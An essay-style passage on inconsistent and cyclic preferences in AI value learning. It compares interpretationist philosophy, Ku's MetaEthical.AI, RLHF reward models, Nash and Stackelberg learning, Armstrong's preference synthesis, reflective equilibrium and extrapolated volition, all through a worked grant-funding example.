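Elliott's reply convincingly defends Lewis and weakens the objection to interpretationism in general, but it does less to help us interpret a particular person. Lewis only sketched the principles of humanity, and he conjectured that at most one interpretation could satisfy all the constraints perfectly. He expected any remaining ambiguity to reflect real indeterminacy in the person, as in "the confused desires of the compulsive thief".

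Hattiangadi and Stefánsson can accept that last point, since they object only to ambiguity beyond what is unsettled in Karla's own mind. If the funder has never decided how to weigh cost against her trust in the directors, an interpretation that leaves the weights open describes her better than one that sets them.

### Can an interpretation make someone too rational?

If the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person most rational, it may remove inconsistencies that she really has. Ravi, for example, believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. An interpreter could make him consistent by taking "all taxes" to mean all taxes except income tax. But if he would be embarrassed when someone pointed out the conflict, he probably did mean all taxes. An interpreter could similarly remove the funder's cycle by redescribing her options.

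Williams's account partly guards against this, because an interpreter has to make sense of all of Ravi's attitudes together, and the odd meaning of "all taxes" may make his other remarks about tax harder to understand. Williams's *Normative Reference Magnets* uses his theory of interpretation and assumptions about what is right to explain why the concept of moral wrongness seems to have a stable reference. If "wrong" refers to the same thing each time someone uses it, then a person who calls a lie wrong on Monday and permissible on Tuesday has contradicted herself, and the interpreter can't explain this away by saying that she was talking about something different each day.

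But the account could still favour an overly rational reading in some cases. Suppose the funder chooses C over A because of C's brochure. We could say she values attractive brochures, which makes this choice coherent but gives her a silly aim. Or we could say she values only saving lives and the brochure distracts her, which gives her a better aim but has her lapse in pursuing it. We have to weigh coherence against good aims to decide which reading makes her more rational overall, and that reading might still be false.

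Elliott argues that Lewis's account avoids the problem, because the best interpretation is the one that matches what we expect of imperfect people. We know that people get distracted, so an interpretation that includes a distraction can be better than one that finds a reason for everything. In *Radical Rationalization Accommodates Rampant Irrationality*, Lipski (2018) instead distinguishes the usual notion of rationality from the kind needed for interpretation, and explains the second kind in terms of psychological efficacy. On this view, we could still attribute beliefs and desires to people who were often irrational by the usual standards.

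Siantonas suggests a standard based on dispositions, although only for beliefs. The correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she is best disposed to know things. For example, someone who follows a station's timetable boards will tend to know more about the trains than someone who listens in on staff conversations. The boards are sometimes wrong, so an interpreter can attribute this good habit to someone and still accept that she has a false belief about a particular train.

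A similar standard for desires might let us accept that the funder is inconsistent. If she usually compares charities by how many lives they save, we could attribute that habit to her and treat her choice of C as a lapse, without claiming that the lapse made sense. But we would need to explain what makes a disposition to want things good, a role that knowledge plays for dispositions to believe. Her choice may also not be a lapse, because attending to cost and attending to trust could both be good habits that lead to different choices. We would then be right to attribute both habits to her, but a trustee still would not know which grant she wants to fund.

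### A formal version: June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku has tried to write a proposal of this kind as a computer program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduces the code, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* gives an outline in English. The aim is to define a goal for an AI system by working out what people would value if they followed their own standards better. The method has five steps:

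1. Begin with a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.
2. For each brain, look for decision algorithms that the brain could be running. These describe it in terms of degrees of belief and preferences. There must be a way of translating brain states into states of the algorithm so that we reach the same decision whether we follow the brain and then translate, or translate first and then follow the algorithm.
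3. Choose the best of these algorithms. It should give a compressed description of how the brain works, have coherent probabilities, pursue its preferences effectively and explain as much of the brain as possible.
4. Use the algorithm to find the person's higher-order norms, which are her standards for deciding what to value or how to decide. Simulate every way she could go on from here. Give more weight to the simulations that are likelier, that better satisfy these norms, and in which her values don't change for unrelated reasons.
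5. Merge the utility functions from the simulations with a social welfare function, a rule that combines several rankings into one. Then combine the results for different people in a similar way.

The third step is a form of charity, but unlike Williams's, it concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and serve her preferences, not whether her aims are good. In the fourth step, her own norms set the standard for her aims. Ku does not specify these norms, but suspects that they require people to bring their principles and their judgments about cases into agreement. Some philosophers would object that a person can have reasons that don't count as reasons under her own norms.

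The method handles the funder's weakness for flattery well. She already rejects that weakness herself, so the simulations in which she overcomes it get more weight.

Her cycle is harder to resolve. If she has a norm for weighing cost against trust, the simulations that follow it may agree on a ranking. If she has no such norm, they could divide equally among A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A majority vote would then reproduce the cycle, and a rule that treated all the simulations alike and all the grants alike could only produce a tie. To pick a winner, the programmer would have to add something that did not come from the funder.

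Ku's method also uses more than behaviour, so it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to relying on simplicity. The method might exclude the reading that the funder wants to do exactly what she does, if nothing in her brain works like a list of approved actions. But we would need a further argument to show that the conditions in the second and third steps exclude every bad reading.

The most obvious objection is that nobody could run the program. Ku assumes unlimited computing power as well as the complete model of the world and its brains. One reader called the approach "practically unworkable", though possibly useful as a model of the ideal. Ku replied that only Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of compression, is known to be uncomputable, and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest would still take an impractically long time. Ku had written automated tests for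 only about 42% of the procedures, generally the easier ones, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

Another reader asked how a middling outcome would compare, under the merged ranking, with an even chance of the best and the worst. A ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine this. Ku accepted the objection and said that the rankings would have to cover lotteries too.

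Readers also asked how the program would distinguish a distortion of someone's values from the values themselves, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answers that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order norms. This gives a clear result when the norms agree. But suppose the funder also thinks that she should be loyal to people who have been kind to her, including the directors who flatter her. She then has one norm for discounting their kindness and another for repaying it, and following either would not be a distortion by Ku's definition. Ku says that we can assess a norm only by appealing to another norm, or to the norm itself if it applies to itself, and the funder may have no further norm for choosing between these two.

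## What does training on human preferences do with inconsistent judgments?

Nobody could run Ku's program, but developers already train language models on people's judgments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method gives every possible output a score, even when the comparisons behind it are inconsistent. A developer who used the funder's choices would therefore get an answer about which grant is best, even though her choices form a cycle.

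### From comparisons to scores

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, the language model learns by trial and error to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first stage.

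The standard reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two answers, the probability that someone prefers X to Y is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y)))).

The formula makes the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their scores. An answer that scores 3 beats one that scores 2 about 73% of the time, and the same is true of scores of 10 and 9. The formula is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options, so it treats any departure from the person's ranking as a random slip. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

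### Fitting scores to the funder's choices

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to recommend one of the three grants, and has the funder compare each pair equally often. The developer then finds the scores that make the funder's answers most probable. A scores about 0.41 higher than B and C, which tie.

| Comparison | Her choices | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
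| C over A | 60% | 40% |

Every prediction is 20 points too low, and more data of the same kind would not help. The best-fitting scores match how often each grant wins overall. A wins 60% of its comparisons (the average of 80% and 40%), while B and C each win 45% of theirs. The scores leave out the preference that is equally strong at each step round the circle, because it doesn't change any grant's overall win rate.

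Because the totals match, the scores rank the grants in the same order as a Borda count, which gives an option one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks below it. With pairwise choices, this means adding up an option's win rates, which gives 1.2 for A (0.8 + 0.4) and 0.9 each for B (0.2 + 0.7) and C (0.3 + 0.6). If B had a higher score than C, the formula would predict that B does better than C against A and beats C more than half the time. B's predicted total would then be higher than C's, but the predicted totals have to match the actual ones, which are equal. The same reasoning shows that an option with a higher total must have a higher score. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that the two orders match for any number of options, and credit the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

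B and C tie even though the funder chooses B over C 70% of the time. B loses this advantage because it does so badly against A. If A withdrew its application, B would be clearly ahead of C.

The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Pásztor and colleagues point out that leaving out a pair can change the winner when preferences form a cycle. A gets the highest score if the funder never compares A with C, B does if she never compares A with B, and C does if she never compares B with C.

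In the last stage of training, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the option's score and τ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot starts by recommending each grant a third of the time. If τ is 1, it learns to recommend A 43% of the time and B and C 29% each. If τ is 0.1, it recommends A 97% of the time, and with no penalty it always recommends A. A modest lead in score can therefore make the chatbot recommend A almost every time, even though the funder usually chooses C over A.

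The scores summarize reasonably well how often each grant wins, but they describe her individual choices badly and do not explain them. If she only wants to save lives and C's brochure distracts her, recommending A happens to be right. If she has never decided how to weigh cost against trust, using the scores settles the question by counting wins, a method she may not accept.

### Would a more detailed reward model help?

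A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then scores the embedding. Two answers with the same embedding must get the same score, so a more detailed embedding may help by letting the model score more answers differently. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) studied how much this can help when preferences form cycles.

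They measure a reward model by its excess loss, which is how much worse its predictions are than those of a model that knows the true percentages. They prove that this loss is the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from failing to distinguish answers that people treat differently, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that the model can detect but no set of scores can match.

In their example, people prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two-thirds of the time. If the first and third answers have the same embedding, the model has to predict 50% for that pair. If all three embeddings differ, matching each preference requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps should add up to about 2.08. But they must add up to zero, because each answer's score is added once and subtracted once.

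For the funder, a reward model that could not distinguish the grants would predict 50% for every pair. Its excess loss would be about 0.098 per comparison (using natural logarithms), all of it embedding loss. A model that could distinguish them and used the best scores would have an excess loss of about 0.085, all of it agreement cost. Distinguishing the grants therefore removes only about 14% of the excess loss.

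Dong and colleagues also tested their theory on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, probably because of how the researchers fitted the scores. With more detailed embeddings, the best possible scores fit the same comparisons at least as well as before, because they need not depend on the added detail. The theory does establish that scores cannot reproduce a cycle, however detailed the embeddings are.

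Developers can also change the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that looks for cycles among comparisons of similar answers. If a comparison in a cycle conflicts with a trusted reward model, the process corrects it or gives it less weight. This is sensible if cycles come from careless labelling. If developers applied it to the funder's judgments, however, it would weaken or reverse one of her preferences, and the trusted model would determine which one. Anyone who deliberately repaired her judgments would also have to choose which preference to change.

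### A game between two policies

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers train a preference model instead of using scores. The model takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. Developers then treat training as a game between two policies. Each policy proposes an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The solution is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time.

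If one option beats every other, the solution is always to choose it. In the funder's cycle, no option beats every other, so the solution is a lottery that picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. This table shows how often each pick wins, counting a grant against itself as 50%.

| Pick | Probability | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
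| A | 1/3 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 1/6 | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 1/2 | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Lottery overall | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Against A, for example, the lottery wins with probability 0.5/3 + 0.2/6 + 0.6/2, which equals one half. A rival that also used a lottery could do no better, because its result would be an average of the results for A, B and C.

RLHF therefore recommends grant A, while Nash learning is most likely to pick grant C, which ties for last in the Borda count. When three options form a cycle, Nash learning picks each with a probability proportional to how far the choices between the other two are from an even split. That distance is 30 points for A and B, 20 for B and C, and 10 for C and A, so the probabilities of picking C, A and B are in the ratio 30 to 20 to 10.

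This rule can lower an option's chance when the funder comes to like it more. If the funder starts choosing A over B 90% of the time instead of 80%, A's chance falls from 33% to 29%, while C's rises from 50% to 57%. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine preferences, had already investigated such lotteries, which they call "maximal lotteries". Kim, Zhang and colleagues note that these lotteries violate monotonicity, the requirement that an option's chance should not fall when people rank it higher.

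The lottery's guarantee also applies only before the draw. If B is drawn, the funder would still choose A over B 80% of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes Nash learning as more pessimistic than RLHF, because it prepares for the worst possible opponent, and questions whether this is always the right objective. The funder has no opponent, and she may care more about finding a good reason for her choice of grant than about how often it would win.

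The lottery is best understood as a compromise between her three preferences, since it does not discard any of them outright. But she never said she wanted to leave the decision to chance. A trustee who funded C because the lottery picked it could not tell her why C was the better grant.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning, in which the players move in turn. A Leader proposes an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to improve on it. The Leader therefore looks for the answer that holds up best against the Follower's reply.

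In the funder's case, the Follower would reply to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. Against these replies, A wins 40% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The Leader therefore proposes A, and the Follower replaces it with C. If the funder keeps asking for improvements, she gets B and then A again. She usually prefers each new option to the last, but the changes follow the same cycle as the broker's trades in the money pump, without the fee.

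Cycling through the options is more useful when the cycle comes from several people, because a user can stop at her favourite, whereas the funder has no obvious place to stop. Suppose equal numbers of people rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and one of them uses the trained system. Nash learning offers each option a third of the time, so she has a 56% chance of seeing her favourite within two independent tries and a 70% chance within three. With Stackelberg learning, the chances are 67% and 100%, because the Follower moves through the whole cycle.

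Pásztor and colleagues tested the three methods on a small language model. The Leader's answers did about as well as those of the model trained by Nash learning. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time, the Nash model's 59.4% and the RLHF model's 65.6%. A preference model judged the answers, so these figures do not directly measure what people would prefer. The Follower also benefited from a second attempt at each answer.

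In a test with a larger model, revision increased the win rate on a benchmark of open-ended requests from 35% to 45%. But on a separate benchmark, it lowered the share of prompts on which the model followed the instructions from 72% to 62%. An answer can win a comparison with the previous one and still be worse at doing what the user asked.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A reward model can also represent a cycle explicitly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, divide the log-odds of each preference into a part that comes from a ranking and a part that comes from a cycle:

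log-odds(X over Y) = r(X) − r(Y) + c(X, Y).

The first part works like the scores in an ordinary reward model. In the second, c(X, Y) is the opposite of c(Y, X), and for each option it averages to zero across the alternatives. The division of the funder's preferences looks like this:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
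| C over A | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

The ranking part puts A well ahead, with C very slightly above B. (B and C no longer tie exactly because this method averages log-odds instead of percentages.) The cyclic part is larger than any gap in the ranking, so a developer who kept only the ranking would lose most of the information in her choices.

This description matches her percentages exactly, but that is not impressive, because it uses three adjustable numbers (two score gaps and the strength of the cycle) to match three percentages. With thousands of answers, the model is less flexible, because it computes the cyclic part from a short list of numbers for each answer. It can therefore make predictions about new answers that could turn out to be wrong.

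Huang and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers. The average score rose from 55.93 to 57.63 with a small language model and from 70.10 to 70.95 with a larger one. Mathematics scores fell from 62.30 to 61.75 with the small model and from 64.48 to 60.11 with the larger one. The average gains are modest, and a difference of less than a point may not mean much, since removing a constraint that the theory relies on raised the average by 0.58 points in one configuration of the larger model.

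The gains also don't show that the model has found real cycles in people's preferences. The benchmark measures how well the model picks good answers, and extra adjustable numbers could improve that without capturing any cycles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part of the model may have captured some of the ranking, because the numbers behind it did not average to zero as the theory requires.

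The division does not determine which grant to recommend either. To train a language model, Huang and colleagues start with the ranking part and add the cyclic part over successive rounds. They prove that the average of the resulting policies approaches the solution to the Nash game. For the funder, that solution is the lottery that favours C.

Koriyama and Liang prove that RLHF and Nash learning give nearly the same result when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. In that case, the first step of a natural procedure for Nash learning approximately reproduces RLHF with each option's average preference as its score, and later steps correct for the cycle. For the funder, the correction is too large to ignore.

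Koriyama and Liang also propose their own method, in which the system moves at random between options and is more likely to move to ones that people prefer to the current one. If the chance of each move is proportional to the odds that the funder prefers the new grant, the system spends about 40% of its time at A, 32% at C and 28% at B. Like RLHF, this method favours A, but it ranks C above B. Her choices are the same in every case, so the recommendations differ because of the methods.

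### One inconsistent person, or several who disagree?

The funder's cycle is in one person's judgments, but reward models usually learn from many people's. The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three options the same score for the three equal groups in the Stackelberg example. Equal scores don't describe anyone's objectives, because everyone in the groups has a clear favourite.

These people need a fair way to share a decision, but none of them has to give up a preference to become consistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of disagreement from mistakes in the data, a difference that a single set of scores can't represent. One user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long, and neither is wrong. But someone who prefers a fluent but false answer has probably made a mistake.

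A lottery makes more sense as a compromise between people than as advice to one person, because it can give each group a share of the outcomes. But Nash learning does not generally give each group a share. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, it always chooses the first, as does RLHF without a penalty. Kim, Zhang and colleagues propose making each option's chance of being chosen closer to the proportion of people who rank it first.

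Pairwise comparisons may not reveal what share of a group has each option as its favourite. Suppose half of a group ranks the options A > B > C and the other half ranks them C > B > A. Every pair then splits 50–50, and nobody's favourite is B. Every pair would also split 50–50 if half ranked them B > A > C and half C > A > B, but then nobody's favourite would be A. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore work out which shares are possible, given the comparisons, and choose a policy on that basis.

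A group of consistent people who each compared every pair could not have produced the funder's percentages, because the limit of 200 on the sum of the percentages applies to such a group as well as to one person who switches between consistent rankings.

Much of the recent work on cycles in RLHF concerns disagreement between people. Dong and colleagues assume that each annotator has a fixed utility function and makes random errors. Pásztor and colleagues analyse a cycle that comes from three groups, each with a consistent ranking. Huang and colleagues constructed the cycles in their direct test from ratings of answers on several qualities, not from one person's comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found that individual annotators contradict themselves, but they measured conflicting scores, not cycles. The stronger evidence of cycles within one person comes from choices between gambles, and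 it is uncertain how common such cycles are when people compare a chatbot's answers.

Developers could investigate this by recording who made each comparison and having the same person compare all three pairs several times. Complete rankings would serve a different purpose, which is to identify the different types of annotator in a group. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot do this and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. But someone who ranks three answers cannot express a cycle, so if the funder had to rank the grants, her answer would look consistent every time.

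## Can inconsistent judgments be made consistent?

A repair is any procedure that turns inconsistent judgments into consistent ones. Asking the funder to rank all three grants at once would be a crude repair, because it would force her to give up a preference without helping her decide which. The grant she ranks first depends on which preference she gives up. If she gives up her preference for C over A, her ranking is A, B, C. If she gives up A over B, it is B, C, A, and if she gives up B over C, it is C, A, B.

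### Dropping the weakest preference, or adjusting them all

The simplest rule is to drop the weakest preference. The funder chooses C over A only 60% of the time, so the rule drops that preference and leaves the ranking A, B, C. This ranking also fits her answers best. If she compared each pair equally often, it conflicts with 37% of her answers, and every other ranking conflicts with at least 43%.

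We could instead adjust the strengths of all three preferences. The margin of a preference is the percentage of times she chooses one grant minus the percentage of times she chooses the other. Her margins are 60 points for A over B, 40 for B over C and 20 for C over A. A least-squares compromise gives the grants scores whose differences are as close as possible to these margins, measured by the sum of the squared errors. Differences in score must add up to zero round the circle, but her margins add up to 120, so the best compromise takes 40 points off each. A then scores 20 points more than B and C, which tie. An ordinary reward model trained on her choices also puts A first and ties B and C, so RLHF makes much the same adjustment without anyone having decided on it.

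Both rules assume that the more often she makes a choice, the more it matters to her. But she might choose C over A only 60% of the time because she has thought hard about that comparison and finds it close, and choose A over B 80% of the time because A is famous. Both rules would then favour the preference she has thought about less.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, has proposed a more elaborate way to make judgments consistent. It starts from "partial preferences", which are comparisons people make within a small mental model of a situation. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who would rather go to a film with a person they like. Their mental model includes the film,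 themselves and the other person, and almost nothing else in the world affects it.

Armstrong identifies people's preferences with these internal comparisons, even when their words or actions differ. This normative assumption gets around his own theorem because it relies on what happens in people's heads as well as what they do. Many judgments combine several partial preferences. For example, *Simple and composite partial preferences* considers whether rescuing a relic from a cathedral would be worth a firefighter's life. The answer draws on the risks firefighters agree to take, the years of life they could lose and how much people would enjoy the relic.

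Each partial preference has a weight, which measures its strength. Armstrong's *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives a rule for combining them. If each preference *i* ranks one outcome, Hᵢ, above another, Gᵢ, with weight wᵢ, the rule chooses the utility function U that minimises

Σ wᵢ · (wᵢ − (U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ)))².

The weight appears twice because it measures both how large the gap in utility should be and how much it matters to get that gap right. Armstrong acknowledges that these could differ, but thinks they generally go together in people. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each with a weight of 1. The first two preferences imply a gap of 2 between X and Z, and the third implies a gap of 1. The rule sets the gap at 4/3, with Y halfway between.

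If we use the funder's margins as weights, the rule puts A about 38 points above B and B about 7 points above C. B and C no longer tie, because this rule changes strong preferences less than weak ones.

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to a cube in the wrong one, with a weight of 20. It also prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, with a weight of 12 each. The order of these preferences is consistent, but their strengths are not, since two gaps of 12 add up to 24, not 20. The rule puts the right bin 10.46 above the floor and the wrong bin 10.46 below it. The robot cares less about eggs, so each weight is 3 lower, and the same calculation gives gaps of 8.60.

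This is an easier problem than the funder's, because the robot's important preferences don't form a cycle. Its preferences between floor tiles could form one, but they have a weight of only 0.001 and Armstrong treats them as noise. His example therefore shows how to reconcile preferences whose strengths are inconsistent, but shows little about how to reconcile those whose order is inconsistent.

The example also shows that the method can go wrong when it fills a gap. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along a conveyor belt towards the exit, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere. The method gives both categories the same average utility, so it ranks an egg at the start of the belt above one on the floor. Armstrong acknowledges that this conflicts with common sense.

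### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about which of one's own preferences should count, or how much. In Armstrong's method, meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences before the rule combines them. For example, the robot's meta-preference for treating cubes and eggs alike has a weight of 1, so it lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1. This moves the results closer together, from 10.46 and 8.60 to about 9.84 and 9.22. Another meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is for counting only preferences that involve the bins. It eliminates the robot's two preferences about the conveyor belt, which have weights of 2 and 1.

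Suppose A's director flattered the funder whenever she compared A with B. She doesn't want flattery to influence her grants, so she discards those comparisons. Her other two preferences, B over C and C over A, give the ranking B, C, A. This repair gives up her strongest preference, and its ranking conflicts with half of her answers, which is no better than chance. But it relies on her own view of which comparisons to trust, so a trustee might have more reason to follow it than rankings that fit her answers better.

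The result depends on how strong the meta-preference is. This table shows what Armstrong's rule gives if the meta-preference reduces the weight of A over B instead of always removing it.

| Weight of the meta-preference | Remaining weight of A over B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | A, B, C |
| 20 | 40 | A, B, C |
| 40 | 20 | B, A, C |
| 60 | 0 | B, C, A |

We can't tell from her choices between grants which row is right. We would need to know how much her wish to ignore flattery matters compared with her preference for a particular grant, and she may never have thought about this.

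People can also have preferences about how their inconsistent judgments are repaired. Armstrong's robot would like preferences to count for less if their strength varies from one question to the next. The method therefore mixes two utility functions, one from the standard procedure and one from the procedure the robot would prefer. The mixture depends on a default weight for the standard procedure, which the robot does not supply.

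Armstrong also doubts that adding preferences is always right. He thinks preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so he combines them using a smoothed minimum, which prevents a large gain on one from making up for a large loss on another. Suppose the funder wants to be honest and kind. One plan scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first plan, but taking the minimum favours the second.

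### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually repair inconsistent judgments by looking for reasons instead of weights. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied this idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the agreement between principles and judgments "reflective equilibrium". A person starts with the moral judgments she is most confident about, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises the principles or the judgments until they fit. In the "wide" version of the method, she also considers rival theories and the arguments for them.

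This method can deal with conflicts that a rule for pairwise choices would miss. Ravi, who thinks all taxes are illegitimate but income taxes are legitimate, could ask himself why he accepts income tax. If he accepts it because it pays for public services, he might conclude that his general principle was too broad.

But the method may have more than one end point, because the funder could make her principles and judgments agree in different ways. She could adopt the principle of saving lives as cheaply as possible and give up her preference for C over A, or she could keep that preference and adopt a principle that also gives weight to trust in the directors.

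The order in which she considers her preferences may determine which ranking she reaches. Suppose she takes her three preferences one at a time and accepts each unless it conflicts with those she has already accepted. She will always reject the last one, so any of the three grants could end up first. Real reflection is more flexible, because she can reconsider earlier decisions. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read moral scenarios affected which principles they later endorsed, so order may still matter in practice.

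Reaching an equilibrium also does not guarantee good judgment. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some people accept both the gambler's fallacy and the inferences that follow from it. These people think a coin is more likely to land heads after a run of tails, and they bet accordingly. Their rule and their inferences agree, but the rule is false. Wide reflection might expose this mistake, because it would require them to consider probability theory.

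Armstrong objects, in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, that it is too easy to reach an equilibrium by having very simple preferences, or none. Someone who is indifferent between everything has no conflicting preferences to reconcile. He thinks the risk of losing something valuable outweighs any gain in elegance. This is a good objection to a machine that aims only at coherence, but it has less force against Rawls, whose method starts from judgments a person is confident about and does not require her to give them up just to simplify her views.

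### Extrapolated volition

A machine could try to predict where a person's reflection would lead instead of waiting for her to reflect. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for the wrong box because he thinks the diamond is in it. In a sense, he wants the other box. The full proposal also asks what people would want if they thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Fred might decide to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but really out of hatred, even though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the decision once his hatred had faded, his extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

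Like Ku's method, this works well when the funder has a motive that she rejects, but it may not tell her how to weigh cost against trust. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists Goodman and Rawls among the closest predecessors of the idea. It includes greater self-control as part of extrapolation, and notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. The funder faces this question if one part of her cares about cost and another about trust.

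Yudkowsky recognises that extrapolation may not resolve every conflict. He calls it "muddle" when, for example, a person would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. If there is too much muddle, or the extrapolation is too unpredictable, he thinks the system should not guess. It could leave the problem to a programmer or shut down safely.

The result may also depend on how the programmers first define extrapolation. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions might lead to different stable end points, though he thinks they could also converge. His later essay *What I Think, If Not Why* describes overlaying the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and looking for what has the most coherent support. That would help if most of the equilibria agreed, but if they divided equally, as the funder's simulated futures might under Ku's proposal,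 no outcome would have more support than the others.

How someone learns about an issue can affect what she comes to value. Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a person who has never thought much about liposuction. She will oppose it if she first hears that it lets lazy people cheat, but she won't mind it if she first hears that it lets efficient people optimise. Both descriptions could come with the same facts, so telling the machine to give her more information doesn't determine which view it should predict.

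Armstrong's solution is to average over possible futures in which she forms a view without undue influence from the machine. Suppose her wish to avoid liposuction would have a weight of 1 in half of these futures and 0 in the other half. The machine would then give it a weight of 0.5, although it would not have that weight in any of them. He also suggests averaging over every order in which a person's meta-values could modify one another. A similar average over the funder's three preferences would remove the effect of order, but if each order counted equally, the three would tie.

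What people care about also depends on the society they live in. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical simulation will end. If the same person could have grown up to be either, extrapolating from one life might not lead to the same values as extrapolating from the other. Yudkowsky could reply that people would agree on the most important things if they learned more and reflected together, but nobody has been able to test this.

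### Preference purification

Economists use a version of this repair that the philosopher Daniel Hausman called "preference purification". They try to remove the effects of mistakes from a person's choices and recover the preferences that remain. For example, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who proposed using "nudges" to improve people's choices, judge decisions by what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

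Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that correcting the shell's errors would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. In their view, psychology gives us no reason to expect such an agent to exist.

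One of their arguments concerns a cafeteria in which customers tend to choose whatever is at the front. Suppose a customer picks cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he may still want the cake more when it is at the front, because seeing it there makes him want it. He has not made a mistake in reasoning, so correcting his reasoning would not make his preferences consistent.

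The objection doesn't rule out correcting particular mistakes. If the funder agrees that C's brochure should not matter, an economist can discount its influence without assuming that she has an inner ranking of every possible grant. But the funder's preferences may still form a cycle after the economist has removed every influence she rejects. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that the economist should not then assume that another mistake remains.

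Some economists try to purify choices without assuming that the person has a complete underlying ranking. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set aside choices made under conditions known to be misleading. They then count X as better than Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. This rule prevents cycles, but it would leave the funder's three grants unranked, because she sometimes chooses each grant over each of the others.

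### Parfit's mere addition argument

An acceptable way to make someone's judgments consistent is hardest to find when she has thought about each one and still believes them all. The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100, where any life with a welfare above zero is worth living. We add another 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 50, without affecting anyone else. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people are glad to be alive. Then we change everyone's welfare to 80. This raises the total from 150,000 to 160,000 and removes the inequality, so it seems to be an improvement. Two thousand people at 80 therefore seem better than 1,000 people at 100.

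We can repeat the two steps. Each time, we double the population by adding people with half the welfare of those already there, and then give everyone 80% of the previous level.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare |
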